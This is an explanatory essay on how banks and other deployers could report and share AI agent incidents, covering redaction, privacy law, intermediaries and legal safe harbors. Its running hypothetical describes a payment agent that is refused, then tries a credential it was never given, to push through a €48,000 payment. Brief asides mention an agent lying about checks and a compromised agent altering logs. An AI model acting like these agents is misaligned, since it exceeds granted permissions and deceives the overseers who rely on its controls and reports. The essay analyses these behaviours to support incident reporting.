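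Members would have to preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials, which a bank's loss record leaves out. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does.

Suppose the bank belonged to SAFE, an outside company ran its payment software, and the borrowed credential had worked. The bank would tell the affected company as soon as possible. It would have 72 hours to notify customers of a "credible" exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. Within 30 days it would publish a preliminary factual account, where appropriate and subject to security, legal and investigative limits. Within 90 days it would report on its repairs.

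In the original case, where the payment system belonged to the bank and rejected the credential, none of the three main triggers clearly applies. The agent did not get into another organization's system, no customer data leaked, and the agent had stopped before anyone suspected it. Whether the bank had to report would depend on which near misses SAFE decided to include.

SAFE would analyze the reports for recurring failures and recommend controls. It might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and example configurations, according to the Linux Foundation. These would be much more useful to deployers than an annual summary. A bank could use a detection rule to search its own logs for agents that try a second credential after a refusal, and an evaluator could run a published test on new models.

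SAFE has a weaker link to developers. The draft invites AI developers to take part, but in August neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. SAFE would notify affected organizations, but the model's developer might not count as one if nobody had entered its systems. The developer might then have to wait for a public report.

Banks might also hesitate to join, because SAFE has no safe harbor (discussed later under legal protection) and many of them would find the 30-day public account hard to accept. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but he said this in the week of the launch, before anyone had to send in a report. The payments industry has shown some interest. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* lists Visa among the alliance's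 new members.

SAFE's founders modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once used that system after he flew through a corner of restricted airspace. He thought he had permission to enter because another transmission had drowned out part of the controller's message. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have led to a collision.

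Accascina argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that pilots trust the system because NASA is a public body that neither regulates them nor competes with their employers. SAFE has no equivalent body. Its draft recommends neutral, independent governance, but governments would only be observers. Accascina also wants the reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default. Otherwise, companies outside SAFE would keep making mistakes that its members already understood.

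I would add a more practical concern for banks, which is whether their suppliers and competitors could read what they sent.

SAFE does not appear to have started taking reports. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a current request for comments.

### Business alliances, sharing centers and public databases

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure is a coalition of large finance, energy and telecoms companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and AT&T. It identifies systemic risks, shares insights and improves crisis planning. According to FStech's *JPMorgan chief 'scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group'*, which cites Reuters, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has personally asked the heads of large banks and technology firms to join an expanded version that would deal with AI. The organizers want to finalize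 the group by the end of 2026 and advise the Trump administration on policy.

Such a group could help a bank's leaders learn what worries their counterparts elsewhere. It is less likely to hear about a failed credential in a payments department, because someone would first have to decide that the failure was important enough to raise with a chief executive.

The sector information-sharing centers work at a more useful level. For example, banks' security teams use the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center to warn one another about attacks, often with technical details that help others block them. Hospitals have a similar center. These teams already know and trust one another, so the centers might be a natural place to share agent incidents. But their warnings mostly concern outside attackers. A warning about an agent would need to describe the model, the task and the permissions,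 and the center would need a way to pass it to the developer.

Public databases are open to everyone, but they depend heavily on what has already become public. The OECD's monitor draws on news reports. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The AIAAIC Repository accepts submissions too, but it defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so the blocked payment would not qualify unless the bank or one of its employees publicized it.

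Government discussions of information sharing can also overlook deployers. The slides from a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe an exchange among AI developers, researchers, governments and civil society. They also list "industry", which could include banks and hospitals, as a key participant, but they do not name companies that use AI as a group with its own evidence to contribute.

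### Should deployers have to report near misses?

The main argument for a duty to report near misses is that they can reveal the same behavior as harmful incidents. The payment-repair agent would have acted the same way if the payment system had accepted the borrowed credential. If a law requires a report only after harm occurs, reporting depends on the bank's controls and luck, and by then the same model may have caused losses elsewhere.

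Near misses can also be easier to investigate because at least one control has worked, the systems are usually intact, and there may be no injured customer preparing to sue. But a bank has little reason to report near misses voluntarily, since it has no incentive comparable to the capital incentive that helped start ORX.

Aviation is a popular example, but it doesn't settle the case for a legal duty to report, because NASA's system is voluntary. Pilots who report promptly get limited immunity for inadvertent violations, and air traffic controllers can often see a violation without a report, as a reader of Accascina's article pointed out. Pilots therefore have a reason to report first. Outsiders usually can't see what an agent does inside a bank, so a voluntary system might work less well there.

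The most serious objection to a reporting duty is the number of reports it would produce. Suppose a large bank's agents complete 200,000 runs a day, and one run in 1,000 includes an attempt that might exceed the agent's authority. The bank would have to file 200 reports a day, or 73,000 a year. Forty such banks would file about 2.9 million a year, and in less than three years would match the 7.8 million device reports in the study of the FDA's records from 1997 to 2018.

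These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much lower or higher. But somebody has to read the reports, and Sidhu and colleagues already describe sorting through automated alerts as a significant burden. A small hospital could spend its limited safety budget on paperwork about harmless refusals. If companies had to file this many reports, they might also write as little as possible in each one, which is already a weakness of the FDA's device reports.

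The term "near miss" is also hard to define. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real) finds it unclear even in cybersecurity, where companies have stopped attacks for decades. The paper proposes four categories, based partly on whether a person or a system intervened. Agents make the term harder to apply because they often try something, get an error and try something else, and many of these blocked attempts are ordinary trial and error.

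A broad duty to report could discourage good controls. A bank that restricts its agents tightly will record more blocked attempts than a bank with loose permissions, where the same actions would succeed. If regulators or newspapers judged danger by the number of reports, the careful bank would look worse.

These objections apply much less to a narrow duty. A rule could require a report only when a control refuses an agent's action and the agent then tries to get around the refusal with access that nobody gave it for the task. The payment-repair agent's second attempt would qualify, but not its first, which only exceeded the limit. Deployers could group repeated attempts by the same version of a model into one report, and report other near misses voluntarily. CSET's proposal to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting would allow this. California's deception clause and the EU's duty to report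 risks show that a law can require a report even if no harm has occurred.

Even a narrow duty would create work for banks, which would have to search their logs for such attempts and decide which ones qualified. Nobody knows how many they would find. A trial at a few large banks, with reports going to both the developer and a neutral body, could provide an estimate before lawmakers extended the duty to every small bank and hospital.

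## How to share a record without exposing the company or its customers

A report that could help a developer fix a model contains far more information than a loss record does. The bank's entry for a lost €48,000 has nine short fields, none of which names the customer. The trace of the payment-repair agent's run includes the customer's name and account number, the bank's instructions to the agent, and a working credential along with the folder where the agent found it.

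*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report about a compromised agent should contain. It should include all messages and reasoning, the data the agent read or changed, every tool call, and the authentication tokens it used. A bank that sent all this would help the recipient investigate, but might also help someone break into its systems. The paper separates what a company should log from what it should disclose, and leaves open how much to disclose.

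### What the bank may not pass on

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data and may share only what the purpose requires. If a bank shares a record of an agent trying another credential, it could hardly justify including a customer's account number, because nobody needs the number to understand why the agent did that. US hospitals face similar limits on patient records, although they can share properly de-identified ones.

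Banks are already nervous about sharing personal data to fight fraud, where the benefit is much more obvious than it is for sharing agent records. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), participants at an April roundtable for the financial industry wanted more support for liability protections when they share personal information for this purpose.

Bank secrecy laws add further limits. Switzerland makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal customers' information. A US bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, which alerts the government to possible money laundering. If the agent had read a note about such a report while repairing the payment, the bank would have to remove every hint of the report from the trace. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a protocol for recording compliance decisions. In such cases, it lets outsiders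 verify the signed decision but not the source behind it.

Banks also generally need a regulator's permission to disclose confidential supervisory information, such as an examiner's findings. If an examiner had criticized the agent's access to the settings folder, the bank could tell the developer about the folder but would need permission to mention the criticism.

The developer's contract may restrict the bank less than these laws do. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, customers keep their rights in their prompts and own the model's outputs. Its list of restrictions on customers does not mention publishing test results. But neither side may disclose the other's confidential information to outsiders, or make public statements about their relationship without written permission. The bank could probably show its trace to an evaluator, but it might need OpenAI's consent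 to announce that OpenAI's model had misbehaved.

Confidentiality also limits what the developer can do with a report. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, treated prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic could share only with employees, agents and advisers who needed it. A developer bound by such terms could not simply forward one bank's trace to another. If a law or court compels disclosure, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* generally require the recipient of the information to notify the party that provided it and cooperate with that party's efforts to narrow the disclosure.

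Feedback has much weaker protection. OpenAI's agreement lets it use feedback "without restriction or compensation". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks contracts, listed the clause as current in July in *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), and warns that the confidentiality section does not appear to exempt feedback from this permission. A bank that attaches a trace to a feedback message could therefore lose some control over the trace. The bank would be safer if it first got a written agreement that the developer may use the record for investigation, testing and training but may not pass it on.

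Traces can also reveal trade secrets. In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) gave agents private files of formulas, thresholds and procedures for 75 specialized tasks. Other agents then learned from the resulting traces without seeing the files. Depending on the method, they gained 44.7% to 67.1% of the improvement that the files provided. Rewriting the traces to obscure the protected details removed this advantage but kept the final outputs and the order of events. In the bank's case, though, a threshold such as the €10,000 limit could be both a secret and important evidence.

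Finally, attackers can learn from a report. The payment-repair trace shows where the bank keeps credentials and which control stopped the agent. The bank can replace the exposed credential before it reports, but other banks with the same setup may need more time. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could attack a company just to make it disclose confidential information in a mandatory report.

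### Recognizing a bank without its name

ORX hides a bank's country as well as its name, because a few ordinary details can identify the bank. Suppose 80 banks contribute to a pool of agent reports, and each report gives the region, the model and the type of agent. One report is about a payment-repair agent. Only 20 of the banks are in the region it lists, five of those use the model, and one of the five has a payment-repair agent. Anyone who knows these facts can tell which bank sent the report.

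The pool could refuse to publish any combination of details that fits fewer than five banks. It would then have to leave out the type of agent or use a broader term, such as "back-office agent", if all five banks have one. This protects the bank but makes the warning less useful to others that use payment agents. It does less to hide the bank from the developer, which may already know which customers used the model and when.

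Removing names from the trace may not help much either. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They removed usernames, file paths and web addresses, then used similarities in the prompts to match recent sessions to older ones whose users they knew. They re-identified 50–75% of roughly 30 known users in at least one session, and wrongly matched no more than 10% of unknown users. Rewriting the prompts to hide personal style barely helped.

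A developer that holds a bank's earlier prompts would be in a similar position to these researchers. Recognizing the bank might be easier than recognizing a programmer, because companies often reuse the same long instructions. Contracts may forbid the developer from trying, and with zero retention it might have no older prompts to compare.

AI tools can also use the web to identify people. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific publications. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested defenses on 143 synthetic interviews based on real people, each of whom at least one AI system had already identified. With names masked, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left ordinary phrases about people's jobs and projects intact.

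The 85.3% covers only interviews that AI systems had already traced to a person, so it is not a general rate. Agent traces from a payments department contain fewer biographical details than the interviews, but they can contain the bank's product names, error messages and internal vocabulary, which a name filter could easily miss.

### What redaction does to the evidence

Redaction can remove the evidence and still leave the customer identifiable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on three invented data workflows, with faults such as returning the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program read each exported trace and proposed a repair, and the researchers then reran the workflow to check the output.

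With the full traces, the output was correct in all 210 runs with a planted fault. After a filter deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number or key, it was correct in only 140. The program could no longer check whether the records belonged to the right customer. But an attacker with a list of 32 possible customers could still identify the right one in 225 of 240 runs, because identifiers remained elsewhere in the trace, sometimes in encoded form.

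Two other methods worked much better. One replaced the identifiers with a statement comparing them, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". The other gave each customer a stand-in name that stayed the same throughout a run. With either method, all 210 outputs were correct and the same attack identified nobody. A second diagnostic program, written independently, succeeded in all 42 faulty runs with stand-in names, 39 with stated comparisons, and 28 with the filter.

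An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of 240 runs, whichever method the researchers used. Removing certain counts from the version with stated comparisons stopped this attack without affecting the first program's repairs. The researchers also designed the stand-in names around the identifier formats in their test, so a real bank should expect some leaks.

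The table applies the main choices to the payment-repair agent's run.

| Detail | Coded fields only | Names, amounts and secrets deleted | Stand-ins and stated comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and account | Absent | Deleted | "Customer 1" |
| €48,000 payment, €10,000 limit | Absent | Deleted | "Over the agent's limit" |
| Borrowed credential | "Unauthorized credential" | Deleted | "Credential B, issued to another program" |
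| Instruction to clear the queue | Absent | Kept | Kept |
| Two refusals | "Blocked" | Error text, without server names | Error text, with "Server 1" |
| Model version | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Could the developer find the cause? | No, but it could look for similar cases | Perhaps, with questions to the bank | Probably, if it can reproduce the behavior |

If the bank deletes both credentials, the second attempt looks like an ordinary retry. If it replaces them with stand-ins, the developer can see that the agent changed credentials, and the bank can add from its own register that the second one belonged to another program. The developer could then recreate the situation with invented customers and check whether the agent does the same thing. None of this requires the developer to learn the customer's name or the exact amount.

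A record containing only coded fields would be the easiest to share. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains several reports. Banks would first have to agree on the categories, and participants at the Treasury roundtable asked for a common taxonomy for agentic AI. But even with a good set of codes, the developer couldn't learn what the agent had read just before it overstepped.

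A very short report can be useful if the developer has the rest of the record. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an agent that put a secret into a web address it was fetching. The incident summary gives the provider the conversation's ID and the unexpected destination, but not the secret or the full conversation. The bank could similarly send the request's reference number and a note that the agent had used another program's credential. This would work only while the developer had a copy of the record and permission to read it.

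### Keeping the full trace away from the developer

A trusted intermediary could read traces from many banks and publish only the patterns. It might notice, for example, that agents at forty banks had begun borrowing credentials after the same model update. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reporting. Confidential reporting seems best here because the intermediary could relay the developer's questions, as PwC did for ORX.

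The intermediary would also become an attractive target. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) warns that a shared system can give one operator records of many organizations' behavior. Privacy and secrecy law would apply to what the banks sent, so they might have to remove customer details before sending the intermediary the trace. If the intermediary published only a pattern, the developer would know what to look for but might not have enough detail to find the cause.

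The bank could instead keep the trace and run the analysis itself. The developer would send a program that searches for, say, an agent using a second credential after a refusal, and the bank would check the results before returning them. Anthropic and OpenAI already offer monitoring of conversations that the customer stores, so part of the technology exists. The main drawback is that the developer finds only what it thought to search for. For an unfamiliar failure, the bank might have to let one of the developer's engineers read the trace at the bank.

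*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) proposes another way to keep identifying values at the company. The company replaces each value in the shared record with a digest, a kind of digital fingerprint calculated from the value. Two records with the same digest probably refer to the same value. But account numbers follow known formats, so an outsider could calculate the digest of every possible number and look for a match, unless the company also used a secret key to calculate the digests.

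Statistical privacy methods are useful for publishing totals. The best-known one, differential privacy, adds random noise so that the result reveals little about whether any one bank contributed. Formally, a publishing method M satisfies it if, for any two pools D and D′ that differ by one bank and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Suppose the pool counts the banks whose agents have borrowed a credential, and before publishing the count adds noise drawn from a standard distribution, where the noise has an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the published count is off by two banks on average, and one bank's participation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65.

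An error of two hardly matters if 40 banks have seen the behavior. If only one has, the published figure could easily be zero or three, and readers couldn't tell whether the problem was real. The method therefore works poorly for the first report of a new kind of failure, which may be the report a developer most needs.

Without such noise, even totals can reveal information about individual companies. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could submit carefully designed reports and combine them with published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. The pool's operators would need to check who was reporting as well as limit what they published.

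The bank can share different versions with different recipients. It could give the developer the version with stand-ins under a confidentiality agreement, send coded fields to the pool, and keep the original trace for an investigator or court. That takes more work, but it gives the developer the agent's exact instructions, which it needs, without sending them to the pool's other members.

### Showing that nobody altered the record

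A developer that receives an edited trace might wonder whether the bank removed an instruction that caused the problem. Tamper-evident logs partly address this concern. In a common design, each entry includes a digest of the previous one, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches the rest of the chain. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for the complete record of an agent incident, which would expose any change after signing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises deployers to make their logs tamper-evident.

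A signature cannot show that the log was complete or truthful when it was signed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that signing a record commits the participant to its accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent might manipulate the logs.

The best check is a second log from a system that the agent does not control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document outside a firm. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation, which alone could have made the email look authorized, but the server that issues permissions has no record of approving it. In the payment-repair case, the bank could compare the harness's log with the payment system's record of the two refusals.

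Deleting a customer's name from a signed record invalidates an ordinary signature. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* discusses redactable signatures, which let someone remove parts of a signed document without invalidating the signature on the rest. The developer could then confirm that the bank had not changed the remaining text, but would still have to trust the bank that the missing parts were irrelevant, unless the bank let an auditor read the original.

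## Why reporting can be costly, and what legal protection changes

Removing the customer's name from a trace protects the customer, but the report still shows that the bank's agent overstepped and that the bank knew about it. A court, regulator, investor or insurer could later hold that against the bank. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries and found that people and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting.

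### What a report can cost

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Nobody would sue the hypothetical bank over the blocked payment, because nobody lost anything. But suppose that six months later another of the bank's agents borrows a credential, the payment goes through, and a stranger spends the money. The customer's lawyer asks for records of earlier problems and receives the bank's report on the first attempt. The loss might have passed for bad luck, but the report makes it look like the result of a risk that the bank knew about and accepted.

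A company that investigates an incident may have to give its findings to people who are suing it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing the bank a report on a data breach, written by the security company Mandiant. Capital One argued that the report should stay private because its lawyers had commissioned it for the lawsuit, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without the lawsuit. Capital One had also given copies to four regulators, an accountant and about 50 employees.

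Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which also leaves their own engineers with less to learn from.

Regulators can punish weak controls too. The OCC, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million over its risk management before the same breach. That breach was already public, so the fine doesn't show that voluntarily reporting a near miss would lead to a penalty, but bankers seem to fear that it would. At the U.S. Department of the Treasury's April roundtable, participants suggested "non-punitive approaches" to encourage timely reporting. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, even though the new model-risk guidance leaves agents out. Without an agreed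 standard, the bank can't be sure whether an examiner would see the blocked payment as evidence that a control worked or that nobody had properly restricted the agent.

Listed companies also have to consider their shareholders. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 gave them four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they had decided that it was material, meaning important to investors. One blocked payment would fall far short of that threshold. The more realistic worry is that a candid report will contradict a reassuring public statement. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds, relying partly on internal messages that described its security as worse than its website did. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, but the case shows that such a contradiction can contribute to a lawsuit.

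A report can also start a dispute with the developer, which may blame the bank's loose permissions. The bank has little to gain from winning. According to American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, so a bank that pays $10,000 a year for a model could recover at most $10,000, however much money the agent lost. The bank's own report, meanwhile, might admit that it left a credential where the agent could find it. Wei and Heim describe similar disputes in the car industry, where manufacturers denied to US investigators that defects existed. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problem the investigators had identified. So far, disputes of this kind over AI agents are more feared than documented.

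The insurance risk is newer. Since January 1, 2026, according to American Banker, optional standard wording from the insurance-data company Verisk has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so a bank would usually claim for a misdirected payment under another policy. But any policy with an AI exclusion gives the bank a reason to call a loss an ordinary processing error, and a report that blames the agent would weaken that claim. Any effect on whether banks report is a guess.

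Finally, banks that exchange information with competitors may worry about antitrust law. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against box makers that had exchanged price information, even though they had not agreed on what to charge. A record of an agent's failure need not contain prices, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The worry is more reasonable if forty banks read the same report and agree to stop buying the model, which might look like a boycott, though each bank could make that decision alone.

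### Why a company may stay silent when everyone would gain

Economists have studied this problem in computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled firms that can learn from one another's security work. Sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, but without a further incentive, each firm does best by reading what the others share and withholding its own information.

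Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, also modeled competition for customers. In their model, sharing is worth more to large firms and in industries whose products are close substitutes. This is fairly encouraging for big banks, which sell similar products. But both papers analyze models, not the behavior of real firms.

In an invented example, a report costs a company $50,000 to prepare and adds $200,000 in expected legal costs. The report saves the company $30,000, perhaps because the developer fixes the model sooner, and saves 50 other companies $20,000 each, or $1 million in total. The reporting company loses $220,000, so it has a financial incentive not to report, even though the 51 companies together gain $780,000 after all costs.

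The company gains from reporting only if

B + A > C + L

where B is its own saving from the report, A is the value of any information it can get only by contributing, C is the cost of preparing the report, and L is the expected legal cost. Suppose that every report from another company would also save it $20,000.

| Situation | Reporting company's result |
|---|---|
| No protection, no special access | 30,000 − 50,000 − 200,000 = −$220,000 |
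| Law removes the legal cost | 30,000 − 50,000 = −$20,000 |
| Law removes the legal cost, and contributing gives access to two reports | 30,000 + 40,000 − 50,000 = +$20,000 |
| No protection, but contributing gives access to 12 reports | 30,000 + 240,000 − 50,000 − 200,000 = +$20,000 |

Legal protection alone leaves the company $20,000 short. Letting only contributors see the pooled data, as ORX does, can make up the difference, and in a large enough pool the value of that access can even outweigh the legal cost. But a new pool has no data for its first contributors, so legal protection matters most at the start.

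Another weakness of restricted access is that a company can earn it without reporting its most worrying case. If one harmless report is enough, the company can file that and withhold an event that might lead to a lawsuit. By the earlier calculation, reporting that event would again leave the company $220,000 worse off. An exchange could require members to report every event of a certain kind, but it would need a way to check that they did, and a company that feared lawsuits might not join.

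### The aviation system's limited waiver

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for protecting people who report. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the system followed an investigation of a 1974 airline crash that revealed that different parts of US aviation were not sharing what they knew. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers can file reports. The reports go to NASA, which has no power over pilots, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licenses.

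The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the program's rules, NASA staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions before they tear it off, stamp it with the time, and return it as a receipt. If a report contains an urgent warning, NASA removes the identifying details and promptly passes the warning to the FAA. The analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics, so they can recognize a technical problem without a long explanation.

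Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and a controller notices. The FAA generally cannot use the pilot's report to NASA in an enforcement case, but it can use what the controller saw. If the pilot produces the receipt, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, as the law firm Shackelford explains, but it waives the penalty. The pilot qualifies only under these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
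- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of a violation in the past five years.
- The pilot reported within 10 days of the event or, by AOPA's account, of when the pilot knew or should have known about the violation.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The waiver covers the FAA's penalties, so it would not stop an injured passenger from suing.

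The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to these protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. But the same design has failed for railroads. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part in NASA's confidential railroad system, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

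Railroads may be a better guide than aviation to what would happen with agents. A pilot can decide alone to file a report and has a license to protect. A bank employee would normally need the bank's permission to share a trace, so an exchange for agents would have to persuade companies to take part, as the railroad system did.

A bank supervisor could offer a similar waiver, agreeing not to penalize a bank whose agent inadvertently crossed a boundary if the bank reported it to a neutral body within 10 days, no customer lost money, and the bank had not ignored the same problem before. The payment-repair case would qualify. The waiver would address the bank's fear of its regulator, but not its concerns about legal discovery, investors or insurers.

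### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies rather than individuals. It lets them share "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of how an attacker got past a control, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks the attack, with one another or with the government, even if another law would forbid it. The Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law. Recipients must respect any lawful restrictions the sender places on the information.

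The central protection requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator in accordance with the Act. This protection doesn't extend to the event that the company describes. If the payment-repair agent had sent €48,000 to a stranger, an American customer could still sue the bank over the money, but not for telling other banks how it happened.

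The Act also restricts regulators only in part. When companies give indicators to the government, regulators may not use them to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement. That wording might not protect a bank whose controls broke the law. Regulators may also use the indicators to inform new rules on cybersecurity. Sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice, but the Act has no equally explicit provision for sharing with a developer or another bank.

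Whether any of this covers an agent's own misconduct depends on the definition of a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code (2020) defines it as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the system or its data, for example by weakening security, exposing secrets or corrupting records. The definition does not require an outside or human attacker, so an agent that uses a credential it was never given arguably fits. But the agent in this case was trying to repair a payment on its own employer's system, and a court might not see that as an effort to harm the system's security. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and that some observers want Congress to expand the definitions.

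The table gives a plausible reading for the payment-repair record.

| Part of the record | Does the Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| How the agent found and tried the second credential | Arguably, as a way of getting around a security control |
| The rule that limits the credential to one server | Probably, as a defensive measure |
| The customer's name and account number | No, the bank must remove personal information unrelated to the threat |
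| The instruction to clear as much of the queue as possible | Unclear, since it helps explain the behavior but does not describe an attack |
| A manager's opinion about who was to blame | Probably not |

The Act would be even less useful for misbehavior unrelated to security. If an agent lied to staff about having checked a payment, the developer would want to know, but the bank would struggle to call the lie a cyber threat. The Act also doesn't override contracts, so a confidentiality clause in the bank's agreement with a software supplier would still apply.

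Companies also can't count on the Act to last. It expired on September 30, 2025, and on November 12 Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A law that President Trump signed on February 3, 2026, extended it to September 30 and covered the earlier gap retroactively (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A company deciding in October 2025 whether to share couldn't have known that the gap would be covered. A further stopgap moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

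As of early December, the Act was days from expiring again. The House's version of the annual defense bill would renew it for 10 years, but the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he says threatened free speech (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

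### SAFE and the argument that companies share anyway

SAFE, the draft exchange for agent incidents, has no safe harbor (a legal rule that protects whoever reports an incident from some of the consequences). Axios reports that SAFE's backers are relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence.

Companies were sharing information before the 2015 Act. American banks set up their information-sharing center in 1999. Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion into its systems within days, before it knew whose agents were responsible. These examples suggest that some companies will share without a safe harbor.

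But companies that already share threat information seem to value their legal protection highly. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the 2015 Act, and wrote that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides", according to Starks. They were lobbying, so they had reason to stress the law's importance. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* found the 2025 lapse significant enough to change how companies should approach sharing, but it is legal advice and doesn't measure how much sharing fell. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. This is weak evidence too, because people don't always do what they say they would, but it also suggests that legal protection matters.

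The backers' argument is weakest on what companies would have to share. Threat intelligence mostly describes what an attacker did, and a company that passes it on looks helpful. Hugging Face, too, was reporting on somebody else's agents. But a report to SAFE would often describe what the company's own agent did with permissions the company had chosen.

The lack of protection may therefore affect what companies write more than how many join. Cybersecurity Dive quotes SAFE's deadline for a public account as "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer could use that exception to remove nearly everything useful from the account.

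SAFE could fix only part of this itself. Its members could agree by contract not to use one another's reports in lawsuits between them, but the contract wouldn't bind customers, shareholders or regulators who hadn't signed it. The Linux Foundation also describes the proposal as respecting existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations. A safe harbor that also bound nonmembers would need legislation. Current law leaves a lot to voluntary reporting. The Institute for Law & AI found it far from clear that even the Hugging Face intrusion triggered mandatory disclosure under the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

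### Would protection hide negligence from victims?

A safe harbor can protect a careless company at the expense of the people it harmed. Part of the $200,000 legal cost in the earlier example might be compensation that a customer deserves. The threat of paying it also gives companies a reason to be careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that make companies report data breaches to a state's attorney general. On average, these laws cut the number of consumers who complained of identity theft by 10.1%, perhaps because they discouraged careless security. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when the thief had taken the key. Data-breach complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A badly drafted safe harbor could create a similar one.

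The usual response is to legally protect the report but not the facts, as the patient-safety privilege does for hospitals. A bank customer who lost money could still obtain the logs and question the staff. The customer could not obtain the analysis in which an engineer wrote that somebody should have locked the settings folder months earlier, a criticism the engineer might not have written down without that protection.

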